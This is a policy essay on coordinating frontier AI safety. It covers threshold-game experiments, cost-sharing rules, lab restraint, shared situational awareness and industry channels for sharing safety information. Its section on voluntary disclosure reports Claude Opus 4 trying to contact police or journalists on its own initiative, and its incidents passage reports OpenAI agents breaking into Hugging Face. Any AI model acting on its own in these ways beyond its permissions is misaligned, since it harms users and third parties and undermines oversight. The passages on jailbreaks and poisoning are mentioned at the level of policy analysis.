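Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single student contributed far less than pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four had at least an 80% chance of loss, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. On average, groups that did not know the threshold contributed about half as much as groups that did, although their students had pledged slightly more. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

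The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else gives 15, a student who keeps back one €1 chip saves €0.95, since the chip would have returned €0.05, but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The student then does better by keeping the chip, even though the group would do best to contribute 200.

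By the same arithmetic, if the threshold lies within a range W chips wide, one more chip reduces expected losses by €15/W and costs €0.95 net. Contributing therefore pays only if W is no more than about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
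|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 row, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. At 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a separate confirmation.

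Later experiments gave less clear results. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups began with a very wide range of possible thresholds, which a warning narrowed halfway through. Cooperation increased, though not reliably, when the warning narrowed the range to within 10% of the threshold value, but not when it narrowed the range to within 30%.

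Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, contradict part of the original result. They ran a similar game in Vienna and found no significant effect of threshold uncertainty when members' contributions were added together. Their students mostly kept their pledges, and had played no practice rounds where they could see others behave badly. The expensive tokens also cost only half as much as in Magdeburg, which by the same arithmetic would widen the tolerable range to about 33 tokens, still far short of the 100 in the widest condition. Carlsson and colleagues do not claim to have settled why the results differ. When they changed the rule to weakest link, so that every member had to reach the threshold, groups with a known threshold usually succeeded and groups with an uncertain one almost always failed.

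### How far the experiments apply to labs

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to frontier AI. Safety investments benefit many, but the costs fall on the companies that slow down, restrict a release or keep emergency capacity in reserve. Mengesha expects labs to invest too little as long as they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond. The proposed remedy includes a public registry of response plans. Mengesha also writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg's results support this only for location.

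Labs differ from students in ways that mostly make cooperation harder. In the experiment, the range of uncertainty that cooperation can survive equals the loss each player would suffer divided by the net cost of contributing one more unit. Delaying a model may cost a lab a great deal of revenue, and the lab weighs only the part of a catastrophe's damage that it would bear itself, which could be small compared with the damage to everyone else. Both factors narrow the range, while uncertainty about dangerous capabilities is wide. Some people in the industry doubt that there is a threshold at all.

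On the other hand, there are few frontier labs, they meet repeatedly, and they can often see whether a rival has released a model. Governments can also change the payoffs, which no player in the experiments could do. The direction of the effect probably carries over better than the numbers do. It is a stronger warning for containment, where the weakest effort determines the outcome, than for recording incidents or repairing software flaws, where contributions add up.

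The formula suggests that labs might contribute more if better tests narrowed the range, liability made them bear more of the loss, or subsidies lowered the cost of contributing. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that science could remove enough of the uncertainty about the climate, so they preferred to give each country a reason to join a treaty once others had. They cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which did this by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. Belfield's proposal to reward members of a joint AI project with access to chips uses the same kind of incentive.

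### Three ideas of a fair share

Actors who are willing to pay still have to divide the bill. They could each pay according to the benefit they receive, their ability to pay, or the risk they create. The table applies these three rules to the facility that cost 10 and was worth 6, 4 and 3. For ability to pay, the government and the large lab are assumed to be equally rich, and the small lab is assumed to have nothing to spare. For risk, the large lab's models are assumed to create 70% of the danger and the small lab's models the rest.

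| Rule | Government pays | Large lab pays | Small lab pays | Who is worse off than without the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | Nobody |
| Ability to pay | 5 | 5 | 0 | The large lab, by 1 |
| Contribution to risk | 0 | 7 | 3 | The large lab, by 3 |

With these numbers, only the benefit rule would get everyone's consent, so a voluntary agreement will tend towards it. The rule is harsh, because the people a disaster would hurt most would pay the most, as they have the most to gain from preventing it. Charging each party for the risk it contributes seems fairer to the victims and gives labs a reason to make their models safer, but somebody has to measure the risk and a law has to compel payment. Charging by ability to pay also requires compulsion, but ability to pay is easier to measure. It spares small companies, which helps if one of them is the weakest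 link and needs its money for security.

Whether a country appears to pay its fair share can depend on the rule used to judge it. The United States spent the largest share of its output on NATO's defence, so it looked overburdened. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou that instead judged fairness by Britain's progressive tax rates. By that standard, the United States paid about the right amount because its income per head was high.

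### Who pays now

Taxpayers fund the government testing institutes, and UK AISI receives about eight times as much as CAISI. According to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in 2024, and the same level carried over into 2025 when Congress failed to pass new appropriations. CAISI also received a $10 million grant from a federal technology fund, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025 the fund had transferred almost 60% of the money, and CAISI had already repaid 20%.

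Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year instead. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 staff at about $342,000 each, including overheads. Another $20 million would go to contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million to computing power. CAISI's budget would still be smaller than that of its British counterpart.

The United States spends less than Britain despite being the larger country, which is the opposite of the pattern in the NATO figures. Britain may get private benefits from its institute, such as early knowledge of American models and influence over how others test them. The comparison is also incomplete, because CAISI's budget excludes the classified testing under the June 2026 order.

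If contributions were based on ability to pay, the companies would contribute far more. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). CAISI's annual budget is about 1/72,500 of that. The labs already contribute staff time and access to their models, which may be worth more than cash to an institute. Direct donations would raise doubts about the institute's independence, so it would be better to collect the companies' money through a compulsory levy that passed through the treasury.

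The safety audits that Illinois requires of large developers come closest to charging companies for the risk they contribute. The developer presumably bears the cost, and small companies are exempt. If an audit leads a lab to repair a dangerous weakness, people in the other 49 states benefit too, even if their legislatures have passed nothing. The developer may also pass some of the cost on to its customers, who would then pay for part of everyone's protection.

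Nonprofits supply another part, and most of those who use it don't pay for it. They keep incident databases that any lab or ministry can consult, and they write studies that officials read for free. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, for example, came from a nonprofit think tank with support from the charity Founders Pledge. None of the three fairness rules would require charitable donors to pay, who don't create the risk and benefit no more than anyone else. Donors pay because they care more than others do, much as the actor with the highest benefit-to-cost ratio pays in Varian's model, and their support can end when their interests change.

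### Restraint as a burden

A lab can also contribute by delaying a dangerous model. It gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and its customers wait longer for a useful product, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. That reduction is small if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, so restraint is close to a weakest-link good.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, used to include a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise and relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A related provision allows Anthropic to use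 weaker safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. Mengesha writes that this provision relaxes commitments and does nothing to improve the response to harm.

Under Varian's weakest-link model, the change looks rational because effort above the lowest level is wasted. But every lab can reason the same way, and if each waits for the others, all of them can end up at a low level of effort. The old pledge gave rivals a visible first move to match. It also had some value of its own if the dangers from different models are partly independent, as in the calculation where three labs face separate attacks, because one lab's pause then removes one source of danger whatever the others do. How much Anthropic's change harms the public depends on whether the dangers are closer to weakest-link or independent, and nobody has measured that.

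Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for shared restraint in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. It set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the labs, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, the only step a lab can take alone. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment and Musk posted "Dario is right". Endorsing a slower pace is easy until someone has to delay a product. The labs do not know where the danger begins, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most students facing that uncertainty broke their pledges.

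Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model over safety and security. The example is some evidence for his view, since a company has its own reason to wait if it expects a flawed product to damage its business. It is weaker evidence that a company would wait when the dangers fall mainly on outsiders, or that Meta would wait if a delay meant losing the lead.

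President Trump rejected the idea more broadly. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He had argued earlier that regulation would help China win. This is the weakest-link problem on a larger scale, because restraint by American labs achieves less if Chinese labs carry on. It is a strong objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes China, which Amodei's call for global cooperation would require.

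Antitrust risk is a more practical difficulty. It is probably greater here than in the accord's standards meetings, since competitors who agree to slow their output can look very much like a cartel. A lab that wanted to share the burden of restraint with its rivals would probably need a government's permission first.

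## What is a shared picture of the situation, and what would one for frontier AI contain?

Before labs and governments can divide up safety work, they need to know how dangerous the current models are, what has already gone wrong and who is dealing with it. Each of them knows only part of this. Actors have shared situational awareness when they see the same relevant facts, understand them in compatible ways and expect compatible developments. A common operational picture is a display or record of the current situation, kept up to date, that several organisations use to make decisions. It is meant to create shared awareness, but people can interpret the same picture differently.

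### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

The best-known account of situational awareness, published by the American engineer Mica Endsley in 1995, has three levels. A person first perceives the relevant facts, then understands what they mean for the task, and finally projects what is likely to happen next.

For the lab whose new model can break into the control systems of electricity companies, the first level is perceiving that the model got into a copy of such a system during testing. The second is understanding that dozens of utilities run the same software and that anyone who stole the model could attack them all. The third is projecting what happens next, which might be that rival labs will have equally capable models within months, so the utilities must finish their repairs before then. The lab can manage the first level alone. For the second, it needs to learn from the utilities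 where the software is installed, and for the third, it needs some idea of its rivals' progress.

### Identical awareness or compatible parts

Endsley's three levels describe one person's awareness, and researchers disagree about how to extend them to a group. Some think all the members should share the same awareness. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues argue in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) that it is often enough, and sometimes better, for members to hold different but compatible parts of the picture.

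They give the example of a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser. The analyser shows that the level of toxic gas has passed a threshold, and the firefighter reading it decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles, which is the right decision even though the commander never sees the reading.

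Stanton and colleagues conclude that shared awareness is not always desirable, because people with different purposes need different information. Giving everyone the same awareness could draw their attention to the wrong parts of the task. It is more useful for each person to know who knows what, and therefore whom to ask. The team also studied a Royal Navy training centre that simulates a frigate's operations room. On a frigate, the officer on the bridge can overrule a manoeuvring order from the operations room if it looks dangerous. This check is useful because the bridge officer can see things that people in the operations room cannot.

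Some evidence supports this view. Sorensen's *Distributed Situation Awareness* found that distributed awareness was strongly correlated with good task performance, and that the more effective teams communicated a lot. But the correlation doesn't show whether awareness improved performance, and how the team was organised also seemed to matter. *State-of-Science*, a review of the field, recommends choosing the model of awareness to suit the problem.

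People can also find out too late that parts that seemed compatible are not. In 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM jumbo jet in Tenerife radioed "we are now at take-off". The control tower and the crew of a Pan Am jet took this to mean that the KLM aircraft was in position and waiting, so nobody had reason to ask what he meant. The KLM aircraft had in fact begun its take-off run, and it hit the Pan Am jet.

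For frontier AI, this suggests that most awareness can stay distributed. A utility, for example, doesn't need to know how a lab trained its model. But everyone needs the same understanding of a few things, mainly what the words that trigger action mean and who is doing what. If a lab tells a ministry that it has "contained" a model, both must know whether that includes the copies that customers are running.

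### From one display to many views

The common operational picture began as a military idea. The official US definition was "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command", as Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) reported. Commanders in different places would use the same display to plan together.

By then the Pentagon was already losing interest in identical displays. Under its newer doctrine, everyone should understand the situation but could bring different views of it. Users would also pull the information they needed instead of waiting to be sent it. Four years later, Nextgov's *User-Oriented Netcentric Warfare* (2007) reported that Cheryl Roby, a senior defence official, favoured a "user-oriented picture" because users know best what they need. An Estonian database of military terms, Sõnaveeb's *COP*, now lists both versions, the identical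 display and a picture tailored to the user but based on common data.

Different views of common data still depend on everyone supplying the data in a usable form. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) set reporting policies and responsibilities for the US military's shared picture and required commanders to make local procedures comply with a registry of technical standards. Nobody currently has the authority to require the same of labs in several countries.

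Emergency managers borrowed the idea, and after Hurricane Katrina Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre to provide a common operating picture for the whole federal government. According to the text on FindLaw, this duty extends, as appropriate, to states, the private sector and international partners, and it covers natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters. A blackout caused by an AI model would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a worrying test result would, because no disaster has happened yet.

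The same law, in the U.S. Code section *National Operations Center*, defines situational awareness as information that can form the basis for decisions once it reaches the people in charge. This is a much weaker definition than Endsley's, since officials can receive information without understanding it.

The British definition is more demanding. JESIP's *Common operating picture* (2022), part of the guidance on how Britain's emergency services work together, describes an overview that people create by assessing and combining information from several sources. They ask what has happened, what it might imply and what might happen next, which roughly match Endsley's three levels. The overview can be as simple as a written situation report. JESIP also says the picture should have a clear relationship with the groups in command, something frontier AI mostly lacks.

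### A store of facts or a place to negotiate

*The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (Wolbers and Boersma, 2013) argues that designers of many of these systems tend to treat the picture as an "information warehouse", where organisations deposit facts and others collect what they need. The US incident management guidance of 2009 fits this description, since it aimed to give people on and off the scene the same information. Wolbers and Boersma think a better model is a "trading zone", a term from the historian of physics Peter Galison. There, people from different professions negotiate what the facts mean for each of them, and can agree on what to do without agreeing on everything.

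Researchers observed ten Dutch emergency exercises in which police, fire, medical and municipal officers met in a field command centre, and later interviewed eight of the officers. In one exercise, a gunman held a school class hostage. The medical officer asked how old the students were. The police officer did not know, and the field commander answered "high school students", then established that there were 27 of them. The medical officer objected that it made a big difference whether they were 12 or 17, but got no better answer and dropped the question. Hospitals cannot treat an eleven-year-old as an adult, and might have had to find paediatric care for many children at short notice. The others focused on how many students were inside, because their own work depended on that number.

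In another exercise, a man had opened a gas valve in a block of flats. The fire officer wanted to clear everything within 500 metres, partly because he had seen debris fly a long way in an explosion in Amsterdam. The police could not close off an area that large, which included a railway and many side roads. It later emerged that the Amsterdam site had been much more open. In a similar exercise the next day, a police officer with expertise in explosives estimated that a gas explosion would cause damage only within 25 to 50 metres, and the group settled on 100 metres. Everyone in the first group had heard the 500-metre figure, but they did not properly discuss where it came from or why it was a problem for the police.

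A third exercise involved a ship leaking toxic gas condensate near a grounded fishing boat. The fire officer ordered a screen of water between them and believed there was now enough time. The medical officer had crews on the fishing boat and thought everyone had to get off immediately, before the screen failed. She also expected at least 60 casualties to reach the harbour at once. Both officers knew about the screen but drew opposite conclusions about how urgent the situation was.

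This is a small sample, and people in exercises don't suffer the consequences of bad decisions. But Wolbers and Boersma also found similar disputes in official reports on real events, including a heath fire in 2010, when police and fire officers struggled to agree on closing a smoky motorway. Wolbers later examined the 2019 attack on a tram in Utrecht, where groups in different places formed partial pictures of what was happening.

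A 2018 study of crisis teams, summarised in Psych Safety's *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams*, also offers some support. No single kind of information sharing distinguished the good teams from the poor ones, but in the good teams one member's interpretation was more often followed directly by another's. The good teams also spent longer structuring the meeting and sharing information, and then decided faster. Trainers rated which teams were good, so the result partly reflects what trainers like to see.

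A warehouse of shared information is still useful when people lack the facts. During the attack on the World Trade Center, fire commanders lacked information about the burning towers while police helicopter crews were filming the towers. A video link would have helped the commanders more than a discussion. Frontier AI involves both missing facts and differing interpretations. A government cannot debate the meaning of a test result it has never seen, and once it has the result, it may interpret it very differently from the lab.

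Suppose a lab reports that its model completed a certain cyberattack in three of ten attempts. The lab may find this reassuring because the model is unreliable. A security agency may point out that an attacker can try ten times, which gives a 97% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. A utility will want to know which product the model attacked and whether a fix exists. A database entry reading "success rate: 30%" would be accurate, but it wouldn't resolve the difference between the lab and the agency or answer the utility's questions.

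### Pooling weak signals

Pooling information can also reveal a danger that no single actor has reason to take seriously. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a criminal group is preparing an AI-assisted attack on electricity control systems. A lab then notices a customer asking detailed questions about those systems. The lab thinks such questions are three times as likely if somebody is preparing an attack as if nobody is. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is:

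new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. One signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Meanwhile, a cloud provider sees someone renting computers with a stolen credit card, and a utility sees strangers probing its network. Suppose each of these two signals also has a likelihood ratio of 3, and all three signals are independent.

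| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One signal | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Two independent signals | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| Three independent signals | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |
| Three signals, and two other labs that looked and found nothing | 6.75 to 99 | 6.4% |

If inspecting all the control systems costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth doing once the probability of that damage exceeds 10%. The lab, the cloud provider and the utility would each estimate the probability at 3% on their own and do nothing. If they combined their information, they would put it above 10% and should order the inspection.

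The calculation goes badly wrong if the signals have the same origin. If a security company warns its clients about the criminal group, and the lab, the cloud provider and the utility each forward the warning to the government, officials have three reports of one signal. The probability should be 2.9%, but if they treat the reports as independent, they will calculate 21.4% and pay for an inspection that the evidence does not justify. They may also be very confident in the wrong figure, because three organisations appear to confirm each other.

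The last row of the table shows a different error. A government that hears only from actors who noticed something will overestimate the danger. Suppose each actor would notice a sign 60% of the time if somebody were preparing an attack and 20% of the time if nobody were. Noticing a sign then has the likelihood ratio of 3, but finding nothing is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half. If two other labs search their records and find nothing, the probability falls to 6.4% and the inspection is no longer worthwhile.

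In practice, likelihood ratios are mostly guesses, and signals are seldom fully independent. For example, a news story about control systems could prompt both curious questions to a model and amateur attempts to probe a network. The arithmetic is still a good guide to what a shared record should contain. Each entry needs a date and an original source, and actors need a way to record that they looked and found nothing.

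### A minimum picture for frontier AI

The table lists five things a shared picture should cover at a minimum. The ageing estimates are rough, and actors would disagree about the last column.

| Part of the picture | Who holds it | How fast it ages | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** what the newest models can do, especially in hacking and biology, and how soon cheaper models may match them | Labs, testing institutes, independent evaluators | Within months, or at once when a new model or better tools appear | Everyone, for the general level; testers and cleared officials, for dangerous details |
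| **Incidents and near misses:** what happened, which model was involved, who was affected | The lab, the victim, incident databases | Within hours during an event; the lessons last for years | Victims and responders at once; other labs soon after; the public once the details no longer help attackers |
| **Threats:** who is trying to steal or misuse models, and how | Security agencies, labs, cloud providers | Within days or weeks, as attackers change their methods | Cleared staff, with short warnings for labs and infrastructure operators |
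| **State of safeguards:** which protections each model has, who tested them, how people have got round them | Labs and testers | Whenever somebody finds a new way round them | Everyone, for what was tested and by whom; those who can fix the weakness, for how it works |
| **Actions under way:** who is investigating, repairing, pausing or warning, and what help they need | Each actor, for its own work | Within hours in a crisis, otherwise weeks | Everyone with a part in the response; the public, where it is affected |

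An assessment of AI capabilities that spends six months in review may describe models that nobody at the frontier still uses. President Trump ordered an AI action plan in January 2025 and received it 180 days later. In that time, according to Egan and colleagues, the length of software task that models could complete nearly tripled, and the best score on SimpleBench, a test of basic reasoning, rose from 41.7% to 62.4%. Even an outdated assessment can help with forecasting, because abilities that appear first in frontier models reliably appear soon afterwards in cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable ones.

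Incidents are also difficult because the facts are often split between two organisations at first. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

Without the row on actions, two labs may investigate the same weakness while each assumes that the other has warned the utilities. The row is easy to leave out because it looks like administration.

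### What exists and what people have proposed

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a worldwide shared picture. Governments commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can manage them. Anyone can read it, including governments that have no testing institute. It is better suited to giving people a common background before a crisis than to guiding them through one, because it relies on public evidence and comes out too rarely to follow a live incident. For the same reasons, it mostly covers the first and fourth rows of the table, and only in general terms.

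Other proposals are American and focus on what the US government knows. Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks and a working group of security and technology officials to coordinate the agencies. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers at their labs, and a plan to make information sharing compulsory if voluntary sharing breaks down.

There are good reasons to worry about relying on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic disclosed that when test prompts encouraged its model Claude Opus 4 to take initiative, it often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. The disclosure attracted criticism, although later tests found similar behaviour in several other leading models. A picture based on voluntary disclosure would have shown one strange model when there were several, and made the most candid lab look the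 most dangerous. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a faster process in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). A federal AI risks council would bring together technical leaders from the labs and senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. A single White House official would receive it and have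 to decide what to do next.

Easterly draws the comparison with the months before September 2001, when there was an FBI memo about flight schools and a stream of reports about a coming plot, but nobody put them together into a convincing whole. Egan and colleagues cite the same attacks as an example of agencies keeping information in silos. A common database would have helped with the silos, but failing to imagine what the reports meant is a different problem, which calls for the kind of discussion that Wolbers and Boersma recommend. The council is attractive because it would provide both the database and the discussion.

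A council that looks every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation will usually find one, and with a prior of 1%, that explanation will usually be wrong. The council would therefore need to give the evidence against each scenario as much attention as the evidence for it. Easterly says the council would need no new law, but without one the labs could stop attending or refuse to hand over a model for testing. The Super Intelligence Force could host such a council, though its single report after 120 days is much slower than a weekly review. Easterly's list of participants does not include civil society.

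The largest gap in the shared picture is in biology. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, though they are better organised for cyber threats. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so companies learn from experience how attackers behave. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, and much of what is known about them is secret. A lab may know that its model can help with a dangerous step but not whether anyone is attempting it, while an intelligence agency may know that someone is attempting it but not that the model can help. Export-control law also discourages labs from passing on sensitive findings, because they can face civil or criminal penalties for doing so.

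Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where labs and agencies would share classified information with each other, starting with biology. Labs would supply suspicious patterns of use and findings about capabilities, but no identifiable user records. Agencies could not use the information to punish the labs. The centre would cover threats and dangerous capabilities well, but it would do little for the public or for most other governments. Hersman thinks a fully joint international body would take too long to negotiate.

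### Secrecy, overload and false agreement

A shared picture is a security risk, because a file listing the known weaknesses in every lab's safeguards would be valuable to a thief or a rival. The usual reply is that not everyone has to see everything. Hersman suggests a small core of people with security clearances, one-off briefings for others, and separate compartments for the most sensitive material. Agencies could also write "tear line" versions of their reports, with the secret parts removed so that more people can read the rest.

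This is a reasonable answer to the objection about secrecy, but it has drawbacks. Clearances are slow to obtain and limited to US citizens, while labs employ many foreigners. Removing the secret parts of a report often removes its source too, so readers can no longer tell whether two warnings are independent. A lab might report a suspicious customer, receive a government warning based on its own report, and take that as confirmation. One remedy would be to give each original source an anonymous number that stays attached to every version of its report. Readers could then see that two warnings had the same source without learning what it was.

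Overload is a problem even if everybody has access. Suppose officials are watching 1,000 possible plots, of which ten are real, and each actor flags 60% of the real plots and 20% of the others. One actor working alone would raise 204 alarms, of which only six would be about real plots. If three independent actors pooled their records and raised an alarm only when at least two had flagged the same plot, they would catch between six and seven of the real plots, and false alarms would fall from 198 to about 103. Requiring all three to agree would cut false alarms to about eight, but they would miss roughly eight of the ten real plots. Pooling can therefore reduce overload if somebody combines the signals before passing them on, but forwarding every signal to everyone makes it worse.

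False agreement is harder to deal with, and tiered access may make it worse. In the gas exercise, the officers accepted the 500 metres because the fire service was in charge of the evacuation. An official AI picture would have similar authority, and a utility that sees only a summary would have little basis for questioning it. It would help to record what observers saw separately from what they think it means, and to note who disagrees and why. Someone at each level also needs to be able to ask the people above them how they reached their conclusion, and get an answer. Wolbers and Boersma advise commanders to set aside time for this, although they admit it is hard to balance against the need for quick decisions.

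## What safety information is exchanged, and through which channels?

Safety information about frontier AI is exchanged through a private agreement among six companies, a US clearinghouse for software flaws, and a few laws that require labs to report serious incidents. The same lab may share information openly through one of these channels but as little as possible through another.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

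People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that this leads to badly designed rules. The forum (FMF), a nonprofit body of frontier AI companies, separates the three by timing, direction and purpose. The examples in the last row of the table are invented.

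| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, often before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets set criteria, within a deadline | As soon as somebody identifies the incident |
| Direction | Several directions, among labs, researchers and governments | Usually one way, from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
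| Example | A lab tells its rivals about a prompt that makes models attack power networks | The lab notifies a regulator that its agent has caused a blackout | The lab shuts the agent down while the electricity company restores power |

Sharing safety information is normally voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting it is usually a legal duty. If anything a company says in a sharing forum can also count as a report to a regulator, the company has a reason to say less. Suppose a lab discovers a way around its own safeguards. Telling its rivals is worth $50,000 to the lab because it can expect to hear about similar methods in return. If telling them also creates a 1% chance of an investigation that would cost the lab $10 million, the expected cost is $100,000, and the lab's lawyers will advise against it. The rivals then remain exposed, and the regulator doesn't hear about the method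 either.

The FMF sees a similar danger in requiring labs to report every anomaly, because officials may miss the serious cases among the trivial ones. It would therefore have labs share near misses voluntarily. It also points out that requiring reports does not ensure that anyone has the staff to respond to them.

The FMF's members are the companies that would have to report, and its other recommendations suit them too. It wants labs to help define what counts as an incident and deadlines to leave time for analysis. Its argument against merging the channels is still convincing, but the separation could become a loophole if a lab told its rivals about a serious incident in confidence and treated that as a substitute for reporting it. A sensible rule would base the duty to report on the incident itself, whether or not the lab has discussed it in a forum.

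### The agreement among six companies

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, but xAI and the Chinese labs do not. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. The forum had already helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

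The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities in the models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The second is threats, meaning unauthorized attempts to access or manipulate a model, including who might be behind them and what technical traces they leave. The third is "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm. These include hacking, acting on its own, and helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

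Companies may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety and security:

- detecting threats
- developing models more safely, for instance by training them on artificial examples that address a known gap
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
- finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems

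A lab that learns why a rival's model is so good at hacking may use that knowledge to test its own model, but not to build a more attractive product. This limit is probably hard to enforce, because engineers cannot forget what they have learned when they move to another project.

Outsiders can verify very little beyond these published terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. In May the forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of items shared, describes a safeguard that a company changed as a result, or identifies an attack that sharing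 prevented.

The forum has good reason to keep the details secret, since criminals could use a collection of working jailbreaks. But it could publish how many items members share each year and how long other members typically take to fix the same weakness. Neither figure would help an attacker much. Outside researchers could also run a rough test by privately disclosing a new jailbreak to one member and checking a month later whether it still worked on the other members' models. A fix would not prove that the companies had shared the information, because they might have found the weakness independently. But if the jailbreak still worked on all the other models, that would suggest that members were not sharing the information or not acting on it.

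The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 mandate was to connect companies with governments and other interested groups, but its information-sharing agreement is so far a pilot limited to members. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first and is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

### Gold Eagle

The FMF's members exchange information about weaknesses in AI models. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for weaknesses that AI models find in ordinary software, such as the programs that run banks and power networks. President Trump had ordered the clearinghouse in June. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it with companies that volunteer.

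The White House (2026) promised to find and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". A more modest aim is to avoid duplicated work. If several labs scan the same program and find the same flaw, the program's developers may receive several reports and have to work out that they describe one problem. A senior official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said that engineers from industry and government would confirm, rank and fix the flaws.

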